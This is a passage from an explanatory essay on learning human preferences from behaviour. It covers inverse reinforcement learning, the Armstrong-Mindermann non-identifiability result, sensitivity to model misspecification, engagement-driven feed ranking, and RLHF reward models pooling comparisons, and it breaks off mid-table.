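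Adding up feelings over time also requires a judgment about how much each moment counts. Suppose one afternoon rates 8 in its first hour and 2 in its second, and another rates 4 and then 5. Counting the hours equally favors the first afternoon by 10 to 9. Someone who cares twice as much about how an afternoon ends would favor the second by 14 to 12. The hourly ratings are the same in both cases, so they can't show which weights a person uses. Kahneman and colleagues propose counting every moment equally, but the person may not share that standard.

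Bernheim also doubts that people answer candidly. In pilot surveys he ran with James Andreoni, very few people rated their present happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, although many rated past times that low. The researchers asked one group how happy they would feel after some misfortune, and another how happy they would say they were if asked after it. The second group gave higher numbers, as if people expected to overstate their happiness.

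Bernheim considers the scale a particularly serious problem, because nobody knows what a rating of 4 means to the person giving it. Most people say they would be extremely unhappy with a colostomy, an operation that redirects the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Patients who have had one report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. He suspects that they have changed what they count as normal. If someone answers 4 both before and after an event, her well-being may be unchanged, or it may have fallen along with her standards. Without further assumptions, even ideal data could not show which had happened.

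Patients' willingness to pay for a reversal isn't conclusive either. Kahneman found that people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, so a patient asked to price a reversal may exaggerate how much her colostomy matters. Researchers could look for changes in standards by asking patients, before and after their operation, to rate the life of a fictional person. If those ratings rose, patients might have become more generous with the scale. But this assumes that they judge a stranger's life by the same standards as their own.

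Choices have a similar identification problem, and reports of feelings can help with it, as they might in the dispute between Norman, Norma and Felicity. Bernheim's objections give us reason not to take such reports at face value, but we can still use them together with choices.

He proposes using them to predict what people would choose in situations where nobody has observed a correctly informed choice. In their study of unequal splits, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky combined choices with ratings of particular feelings, so they didn't have to ask people how happy they were overall. But they had to assume that participants used the rating scales the same way whether the participants or the computer had decided.

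## What AI systems must assume to learn a reward function from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function and an AI system learns by trial and error which actions increase the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with what a person did and estimates the reward function that her actions seem to serve. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes it as roughly the counterpart of revealed preference in economics.

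Engineers learn reward functions from behaviour either to imitate it or to find out what people want. As an example of imitation, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the method's success in self-driving cars, which can use rewards estimated from expert drivers to handle unfamiliar roads. If the car drives well, it doesn't matter whether the drivers really cared about those rewards. But when the aim is to find out what people want, it matters a great deal whether they really care about the estimated rewards.

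An engineer has to supply four things:

1. a record of what the person did in each situation
2. a description of her surroundings, including what she could do and where each action was likely to lead
3. a discount rate, which gives the weight she puts on later rewards
4. a behavioral model, which says how she gets from a reward function to actions.

The algorithm then looks for a reward function that would have produced the record if the behavioral model were true. Most algorithms use one of three models. In the simplest, she always takes the best action. In the Boltzmann model, she takes better actions more often. In the maximum causal entropy model, she maximizes her reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions varied.

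### From how often to how much

The Boltzmann model is a version of the Luce rule. The probability that a person picks option c from a menu is

P(c) = exp(βU(c)) / Σ exp(βU(c′)),

where U is the utility of an option and the sum runs over everything on the menu. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option, and has nothing to do with the β that economists use for present bias. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. If an action has later consequences, U includes the discounted rewards she can expect afterwards.

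With two options, x and y, the formula can be turned around. If she picks x with probability p, then

U(x) − U(y) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β.

If the shopper buys the supermarket's loaf on 80 visits out of 100 and the bakery's on the other 20, the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39. The supermarket's loaf is then worth 1.39 units more to her if β is 1, and 0.69 units more if β is 2. The engineer can learn only β multiplied by the difference in worth from her purchases, and so has to assume a value for one to learn the other. This assumption is usually harmless, because changing the units doesn't change which loaf is better.

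But this shopper prefers the bakery's loaf and usually overlooks it. The formula treats every departure from her preference as random noise, but her inattention always leads her to the other loaf, so recording more visits would only make the engineer more certain of the wrong answer.

The Amsterdam snacks cause a different problem. Suppose we set β to 1 and treat the people who had just eaten both when they ordered and when the snack arrived as one typical person, who picks something unhealthy 26 percent of the time when ordering and 70 percent of the time when the snack arrives. Her orders then imply that healthy snacks are worth 1.05 units more to her, and her later choices imply that unhealthy ones are worth 0.85 units more. If an engineer pools the two sets and ignores when each choice was made, this person appears to take the unhealthy snack 48 percent of the time and to be almost indifferent,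 which neither set suggests on its own.

### Maximizing a reward or minimizing its negative

An engineer who doubts the standard models can't learn the behavioral model from behavior alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a way of behaving and so contains all her biases. They assume the engineer already knows what she would do in every situation, but he still has to work out which combination of planner and reward function produced that behavior.

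Suppose Norma's reward function R gives the salad 3, the sandwich 2 and the soup 1, and she always takes the option with the highest score. A second woman has the reward function −R and always takes the option with the lowest score.

| Menu | Norma, who maximizes R | Her double, who minimizes −R |
|---|---|---|
| salad, sandwich, soup | salad (3) | salad (−3) |
| salad, sandwich | salad (3) | salad (−3) |
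| salad, soup | salad (3) | salad (−3) |
| sandwich, soup | sandwich (2) | sandwich (−2) |

The two women make the same choice from every menu, so we could not tell them apart by observing more lunches. Yet the salad is the best lunch for Norma, and the soup is the best for her double.

The same trick works for any planner, including one with realistic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p, written −p, as the planner that responds to any reward function R as p would respond to −R. Given −R, −p therefore behaves as p does given R. So any account in which a person pursues her goals imperfectly has a counterpart in which she has the opposite goals and pursues them perversely, and both predict the same behaviour.

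Any reward function, not just R or −R, fits any behavior if the planner ignores rewards and does what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI system does, its actions are at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the person's behavior.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best action unchanged. The engineer can resolve other ambiguities by watching a perfect maximizer in enough different environments, but Norma and her double would behave alike in every environment.

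### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, gives the engineer no reason to favor R over −R. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, Norma's double is almost exactly as simple as Norma, since adding two minus signs to the program for one produces the program for the other.

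Some useless explanations are also among the simplest. Three of them are:

- Norma's planner ignores rewards and does what Norma does, and every reward is zero.
- Norma always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else.
- Norma always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else.

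The three accounts are that nothing matters to her, that everything she does is perfect, and that everything she does is as bad as it could be. All three are simple for the same reason. If a program describes a planner and reward function that fit her behavior, adding a line that applies the planner to the reward makes it produce that behavior. Another line or two turns a program for her behavior into any of the three accounts. Each account is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation.

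Program length depends on the programming language, but somebody would have to know the right explanation already to design a language that expresses it in a single symbol. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the simplest ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an arbitrary number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also need a standard of rationality for cases where people disagree about what is rational, such as the Allais gambles. These are reasonable grounds for the conjecture, but the argument about the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

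Rubinstein and Salant describe a man who reliably picks whatever makes him least happy. He is a double like Norma's, but economists don't worry about him. Köszegi and Rabin would dismiss the theory that someone chooses this way as absurd, and Armstrong and Mindermann would mostly agree. They point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often reach the same conclusions, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. An engineer has to build some of these normative assumptions into the system.

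An absurd theory that fits the observed choices is easy to rule out, but it is harder to decide between two believable ones, such as the two explanations of why people switched from fruit to chocolate.

Examining how someone reaches a decision can sometimes help reveal their preferences. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confident manner that he has the winning hand. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read the code and see whether she was estimating the odds from her cards or from Bob's behavior. Bernheim similarly uses questions and eye-tracking to find out what a person understood. But this kind of inspection works only if the observer has correctly identified what the relevant parts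 of the code, or of the brain, represent.

### Writing biases into the model

The direct way to improve on the Boltzmann model is to add the mistakes that psychologists have found. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, the method considers particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimates a person's biases and preferences together. The paper also showed that noise isn't enough, because the Boltzmann model counts a repeated mistake as evidence that the person likes the result.

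In the Amsterdam example, an engineer could assume that people count delayed satisfaction at half its value, as Read and van Leeuwen suggest. When someone orders a week ahead, all the satisfaction is delayed, so the difference of 1.05 units in her orders is half the true one. Healthy snacks are then worth 2.09 units more to her, and the engineer would attribute her later switch to temptation. Another engineer might assume that people who plan ahead underrate pleasure, rely on the later choices instead, and find that unhealthy snacks are worth 0.85 units more. Both engineers model a bias, but they reach opposite conclusions about which snack is worth more to her because they assume different biases.

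Knowing how a person is biased can help in learning her reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) argue in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person can reveal more about her rewards than a perfectly rational one. In one example, two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but an engineer has to know that she is an optimist to interpret her choice correctly.

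In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed learning people's biases from their behavior across a set of similar tasks, instead of listing the biases in advance. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Shah and colleagues concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, as one would expect from the theorem. One way to supply some knowledge is to start with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising start. It makes the learned planner more likely to end up near Norma than near her double, because the search begins closer to Norma.

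More recent researchers have mostly modeled one particular limitation in detail. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains apparently irrational behavior by imperfect memory, and gives an algorithm that infers, as a person acts, how her memory works. The method assumes that she knows how the world responds to her actions and that the algorithm has the same information. The paper describes its memory model as probably too simple for real people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models attention instead, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models how far ahead people look.

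All such models can go wrong if the person changes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on human errors assumes people act the same way throughout. It studies someone who is still learning what to do, and makes weaker assumptions about her than noisy optimality.

An engineer can also see mistakes where there were none, because records such as those from hospitals may leave out something the decision-maker knew. Suppose a doctor withholds a drug because the patient looks frail, but the records contain only blood tests. Her decision may look like an error, or like a sign that she puts little value on treating the illness. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal.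 If a small change is enough, the apparent error may come from gaps in the records. Here the observer is wrong about what was known, whereas in the example of Norma's yellow box the chooser was.

### How much damage a slightly wrong model does

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the learned reward function. Hong and colleagues found reasons for both worry and optimism.

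They prove that a tiny error in the model of how people choose can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. In a simple example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. If her taste parameter θ is close to 1, she likes high numbers, and if it is close to 0, she likes low ones. The engineer sees her choose 0.9 once and infers from his Boltzmann model that θ is high. But suppose people with very low θ are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, they still hardly ever choose from it, so the model describes their behaviour almost perfectly. Yet the one choice the engineer saw falls in that interval, so θ may be close to 0.

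This example is contrived, because the quirk has to match the data. Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If behavior responds smoothly to the reward function, in a sense called strong log-concavity, then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds and the error in the model is the divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities of each action. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the reward. Roughly speaking, the condition requires that once an option has become less attractive as some reward rises, it doesn't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems violate it.

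They tested the idea on simulated people who had to cross a grid with lava on it, and who either underestimated the chance of slipping or focused too much on nearby rewards. They also had ten people play a video game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad, with the pad's location as the unknown reward. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An engineer who assumed that they were skilled pilots could mistake where they crashed for where they wanted to land. The estimated location became steadily more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model closer to the players' actual behavior.

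In these experiments, the algorithm had to learn a single number. The theory also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best. Hong and colleagues deliberately set aside ambiguity, but the example of Norma and her double shows how much that leaves out.

Skalse and Abate study how wrong each standard model of behaviour can be and still give the right answer. If the engineer wants only to learn which course of action is best for a person, the model that assumes perfect choice must be exactly correct. The Boltzmann model gives the right answer as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. This condition is close to the assumption behind Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index, and the shopper who overlooks the bakery's loaf violates both. If the engineer also wants to know how the person would rank every other course of action, the Boltzmann model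 can have the wrong value of β but must otherwise be correct.

Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured the size of the errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Their scale runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all courses of action the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. If the engineer is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about where actions lead, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5.

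Large gains and losses can cancel at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose that in some part of a person's life she loses 99 units now and gains 100 one period later. If she values the next period at 0.99 of this one, the exchange is worth −99 + 0.99 × 100 = 0, so her behavior can't show whether it belongs in her reward function. If the correct figure is 0.98, it is worth −1. With amounts a thousand times as large, it is worth −1,000, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so an engineer could easily be wrong about this figure by more than 0.01.

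Skalse and Abate also criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring errors by comparing the numbers in two reward functions, because the numbers can be close even when the rankings are opposite. For example, a reward function that gives the salad 0.01 and the soup 0 differs very little numerically from one that gives the salad 0 and the soup 0.01.

The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate show that no guarantee can cover every possible reward function, but they accept that restricting the possibilities could help, provided the true reward function isn't excluded. Hong and colleagues show that errors can shrink gradually when an engineer already knows almost everything about the task. I expect the results from the landing game to carry over well to other narrow tasks but poorly to learning what people want from their lives.

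An algorithm can also be wrong about which options a person could choose from. According to Skalse and Abate, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) found that this error can be catastrophic. An engineer who assumed that the customer in the two-aisle supermarket could see everything in stock would be wrong about her tastes in the same way that P* is.

### What a system could do with a partial ranking

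Reward learning is a form of model-based inference, so it has the weaknesses that Bernheim found in that approach. The closest economic method, dynamic discrete choice, also estimates rewards from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a recent result that the rewards have only one possible value if some known way of behaving has an average reward of zero in every situation. This condition fixes the level of the rewards, but only if the analyst has already specified how people decide.

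P* avoids that question, at a price.

| | Reward learning | P* |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | choices and a model of how people decide | choices from every menu, with the frame recorded each time |
| What it returns | a number for each outcome | a ranking of some pairs |
| Effect of a random slip | little, given enough data | can remove a pair from the ranking |
| Effect of a repeated mistake | distorts the rewards unless the model includes it | distorts the ranking unless the analyst excludes those choices |

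Random slips make P* hard to use on the records that computers collect. If a person picks the worse of two options 2 percent of the time, the chance that she picks the better one 100 times in a row is 13 percent. In the Boltzmann model, she picks each option some of the time, so with enough data P* would rank nothing. An engineer would have to exclude obvious slips, or require only that she pick one option much more often than the other in every frame.

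Even so, a partial ranking could be useful. Suppose an assistant orders dessert for Joe, whose choices depend on which dessert the cafeteria puts at the front of the counter. These made-up utilities describe his choices.

| | Utility with cake in front | Utility with fruit in front |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 3 | 2 |
| Fruit | 2 | 3 |
| Yogurt | 1 | 1 |

P* ranks cake and fruit above yogurt but doesn't rank cake against fruit. The assistant can therefore rule out yogurt whenever either of the others is available. To choose between cake and fruit, it can ask Joe, order some of each, or leave the decision until he is at the counter. But if it asks, Joe may pick whichever dessert it mentions first.

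A system trained to maximize one number would instead average the two columns. If the cafeteria puts cake in front on 70 percent of days, cake averages 2.7 and fruit 2.3, so the system always orders cake, treating an effect of the cafeteria's layout as one of Joe's preferences.

Engineers already have ways to store a ranking with gaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several, including rewards with more than one number, utilities given as a range, and networks of conditional preferences, such as preferring white wine to red if the main course is fish. The table for Joe is a reward with more than one number. Under the conditions of Bernheim and Rangel's result about committees, one option ranks above another in P* exactly when it has the higher number in every column.

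Systems that use multi-objective reinforcement learning train on rewards of this kind, but they still need a rule for deciding what to do when the numbers conflict. Tan and colleagues explain that the rule might always put one number first, or maximize one while keeping the others above some minimum. An engineer who adds such a rule has filled the gaps in the ranking, but at least the rule is explicit.

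Another approach is to keep every reward function that fits the evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with such a set for people who don't act optimally. A system that acts only on comparisons that hold under every reward function in the set is following a partial ranking. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, whose beliefs about the world may be as hard to identify as their rewards, and examines which actions remain possible given what an observer has seen. But the set has to be restricted beforehand, because if it contained both R and −R, no option would rank above another under both.

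### Whether a reward function can represent what people value

Beyond the difficulty of finding the right reward function, Tan and colleagues argue that reward functions represent human values poorly even when they fit a person's behavior. Their objections concern time, conflicts between values, and reasons.

A standard reward function scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. It has trouble with the wish to keep a promise because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier. Defenders of reward functions argue that any task an intelligent agent can perform can be described as maximizing reward, but Tan and colleagues respond that this is true only if the description of each moment includes everything relevant from the past. An engineer could add a record of promises made, but would have to know in advance that promises matter.

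A reward function also gives every outcome a single number, so any two outcomes are either equally good or one is better. Tan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equal. If she found them equal, a small bonus for moving would be enough to make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't be. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences.

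She has to live somewhere, so a system that advises her may have to recommend one country. If it represents the gap, it can also show her that her values conflict. A system that has assigned each country a number will instead present the country with the higher number as her preference.

Tan and colleagues' objection about reasons resembles Thoma's argument that people form preferences from more basic desires. Tan and colleagues say that knowing a person prefers one option to another doesn't explain why she does, so it gives little guidance about options she has never faced. They suggest modeling decisions in three steps. The person judges each option by separate standards, such as health or beauty, then weighs those judgments against one another where she can, and then acts. They largely accept that a reward function can represent this by treating health and beauty as features with weights,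 but object that it assumes the weights always exist. They also doubt that concepts such as helpfulness can be reduced to features that a system could observe.

They concede that reward functions have the important practical advantage of being compact. A complete list of a person's comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and would help little in predicting new choices. More flexible representations also make it harder to tell what somebody wants. If a utility function can score whole sequences of actions, someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may simply value that exact sequence, and we learn nothing about her taste in fruit.

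To make the inference manageable, Tan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, an idea called resource rationality. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. This assumption gives more weight to choices people have thought about for longer, and it may rule out Norma's double, since deliberately doing the worst thing is not a sensible way to save effort. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier doubted this idea. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and that treating biases as efficient adaptations would mean assuming that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they reject.

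Resource rationality is more believable than perfect rationality, but it is still a normative assumption. It works best for errors that come from complexity, such as underestimating compound interest. It is less helpful with the Amsterdam snacks, because choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar takes little thought on either occasion.

Tan and colleagues still think reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. A driver choosing a route may be happy to pay a fixed amount in tolls for each minute saved, and a system that learned this rate from her past trips would probably serve her well. But the woman deciding whether to emigrate may have no such rate for a system to learn.

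## What clicks and ratings say about what users want

Most of the choices that AI systems learn from are clicks, viewing times, likes and ratings, which are much smaller than a decision to emigrate. Each is a choice from a menu, such as watching another video or closing the app, or marking one of two chatbot answers as better. Each also has a frame. The user may be tired or in a hurry, the next video may start by itself, and a rater is answering one particular question.

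Companies that rank content usually treat users' choices as revealed preferences. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. A user who lingers on a tweet may want more like it, or she may have been unable to look away.

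### Chips, salad and the length of a visit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. Refilling the bowl may please the guest, or it may annoy him if he was hoping the host would take it away. If he had emptied a bowl of salad instead, a refill would be more likely to please him. In their model, the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm it does comes from misreading their behavior.

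Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who works through a stream of items under the control of two systems, one impulsive and one reflective. After each item, the impulsive system takes over with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness, and she continues without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, she uses the reflective system to decide whether to continue, correctly predicting how often impulse will take over later.

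While her interest lasts, each item is worth v on average to the reflective system. After each item, her interest survives with probability q. Every item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Her interest therefore lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. When it runs out, impulse keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) items, which give her nothing and still cost W each. So

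welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If her welfare from a visit would be negative, the reflective system keeps her off the platform altogether.

The table uses made-up values, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interest lasts longer | 9/10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop | 4/5 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
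| Harder still | 4/5 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly harder again | 4/5 | 12/13 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that records only how much people watch cannot tell the second and third rows apart. In both, a change of content doubled the length of a visit, but one change doubled her welfare while the other halved it. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, her visits grow longer until she quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the content that produces the longest visits gives the user no benefit.

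Moreish content can be good for the user, since a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose q stays at 4/5 and making the content more moreish raises v from 3 to 3 + p. Her welfare then rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 at p = 0.55 and falls after that. A platform that maximizes viewing would raise p to about 0.94, where she watches almost 20 items and gains nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content differs from the best content for the user, at least one of two things must be true:

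1. The most engaging content is more moreish.
2. It holds her interest for longer but gives her less per item.

The second can happen to someone with no impulsive side. After subtracting 1 per part, a repair video in twenty parts worth 1.4 each gives her a net 20 × 0.4 = 8, while one in five parts worth 3 each gives her 5 × 2 = 10. The platform would favor the longer series.

Engagement is a good guide when no content on the platform is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Suppose moreishness, p, is never above 0.05, value per item, v, is always within 0.1 of 3, and a visit to the best content lasts 5 items. The paper's theorem then limits the welfare lost by maximizing engagement to about 1.2 out of about 10. But the platform can't tell from viewing records whether these conditions hold.

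The model assumes that the user's real preference is the one her reflective system holds. This is an assumption about welfare, like the long-run criterion's disregard of present bias. The user understands the content, and she knows before she opens the app how the evening is likely to go. The best reason to discount her impulsive viewing is that she never considers leaving, which makes her a little like the pedestrian who knows where the traffic comes from but doesn't use that knowledge. If she considered leaving and watched one more video anyway, her two judgments would conflict, and nothing in the model shows that the reflective one is wiser.

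### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement and stated preferences differ on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

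Comparing the two lists separates the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow. The table gives each difference as a multiple of the standard deviation of answers about the most recent tweets, which measures how widely those answers varied.

| | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
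| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the most recent tweets, but they liked its political selection less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm chooses the tweets, so an analyst who relied on time spent would conclude that the algorithm serves users well.

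This is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences conflict over political tweets, but it doesn't show that either is mistaken, because the survey didn't test whether users had misunderstood anything. Someone may read an infuriating tweet to the end because she thinks the subject matters, and later say she wants fewer like it because it spoiled her morning. She may also give the answer that makes her look better.

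The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a user's twenty or so tweets as 1 if she said she wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want to, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the algorithm's feed, and it was less partisan and less hostile.

It achieved this mostly by showing fewer tweets from users' political opponents. The feed contained less hostility toward users' own side, but about as much toward their opponents as before. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it without showing users more from their own side. That rule reflects a judgment about what is good for society that did not come from users' preferences.

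The simulated feed had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which the algorithm had already picked for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from opponents that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured each feed at a single moment.

### Hurried choices in the training data

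If the conflict comes partly from acting without thinking, an algorithm trained on quick reactions should reproduce more of people's automatic habits than one trained on careful choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* with one such habit, favoring people from one's own group.

Researchers asked participants to pick four films from 42, each with a recommendation from a named stranger, and promised a link to watch one of the four. They chose names that suggested the recommender's race and gender, and assigned them to films at random. The name had no bearing on the quality of the film, so it was part of the frame. Some participants had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds. Others had fifteen minutes, and the researchers told them this was plenty.

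In the first experiment, 981 people chose films. Those with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if its recommender belonged to their own group, and those in a hurry were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for the same set of people. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by someone from the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher.

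A second experiment, with 753 white men, fits the theory less well. They preferred their own group by 0.5 points when hurried and 0.8 points when they had plenty of time, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The algorithms trained on these choices still favored the user's own group, by 3.3 and 1.9 places respectively. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes much of the random variation, and then turns small differences in predicted clicks into whole places in a ranking. That explains how a ranking can show a bias too small to detect in the choices, but not why the hurried data produced the larger ranking bias when the hurried choices were no more biased than the unhurried ones.

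Agan and colleagues also examined two Facebook algorithms. One ranks friends' posts in the News Feed, where people mostly scroll and react quickly. The other suggests new friends, whom users say they choose more carefully. The researchers watched by screen-sharing as 662 American users rated posts near the top of their feeds by how much they wanted to see them. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. The friend suggestions showed no detectable bias. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the News Feed gap was 1.11 places, and the friend suggestions again showed no clear bias.

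The two Facebook algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people make the choices they are based on, so this comparison is suggestive at best. The film experiment isolates the effect of haste better. It also comes closer to showing characterization failure, because one hurried participant complained that the time limit was too short to read the recommendations. An analyst who confirmed this by asking people what the reviews had said would have grounds to exclude the hurried choices and train only on the others.

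People can favor their own group even when they choose carefully. Agan and colleagues found that ranking Facebook posts by stated preference would reduce the advantage of posts from people of the user's own race or religion, but the Twitter users' stated preferences favored their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer political allies deliberately. If so, slowing users down would not remove that preference.

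### How a chatbot's reward model learns from comparisons

Companies train chatbots partly on ratings. In a common procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Engineers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

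The reward model predicts the rater's pick with the Boltzmann formula, taking β to be 1. For each comparison, the engineers calculate a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's actual pick. If the two answers score 2 and 1, the model gives the first a 73 percent chance of being picked. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks it and 1.31 if she picks the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as small as possible. If 60 out of 100 raters pick the first answer, the total penalty is smallest when that answer scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than the other.

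The procedure treats the other 40 picks as noise, even if those raters were answering under different conditions.

### One user, two times of day

The same arithmetic applies to videos. Suppose a user picks video A over video B 70 percent of the time at night and 20 percent of the time in the morning, and a platform pools her choices without recording the time of day.

| Share of data from the night | How often she picks A | What the fitted scores imply |
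|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | A is better, by 0.41 |
| 60% | 50% | A and B are equally good |
| 50% | 45% | B is better, by 0.20 |

The user is the same in every row, but the winner depends on when the platform collected its data. If 80 percent of the data comes from the night, A wins with 60 percent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20). If the data is evenly split, B wins with 55 percent.

P* ranks neither video above the other, since she sometimes picks each when the other is available. Relaxing P* to allow for random slips doesn't help, because she usually picks A at night and B in the morning. To rank them, an engineer would need a reason to ignore her choices at one of those times, such as evidence that she is too tired at night to notice what a video is about.

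### Pooling as a hidden election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the time of day, the rater's identity, her passing errors of judgment or the question she was answering. They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count (named after a voting rule), which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and scores that can take any value.

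With two videos, the Borda count favors whichever one wins more often. With three, it can favor a video that loses to one of the others more often than it wins. Suppose another user always ranks the videos A, B, C at night and B, C, A in the morning, and she makes 60 percent of her comparisons at night.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
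| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

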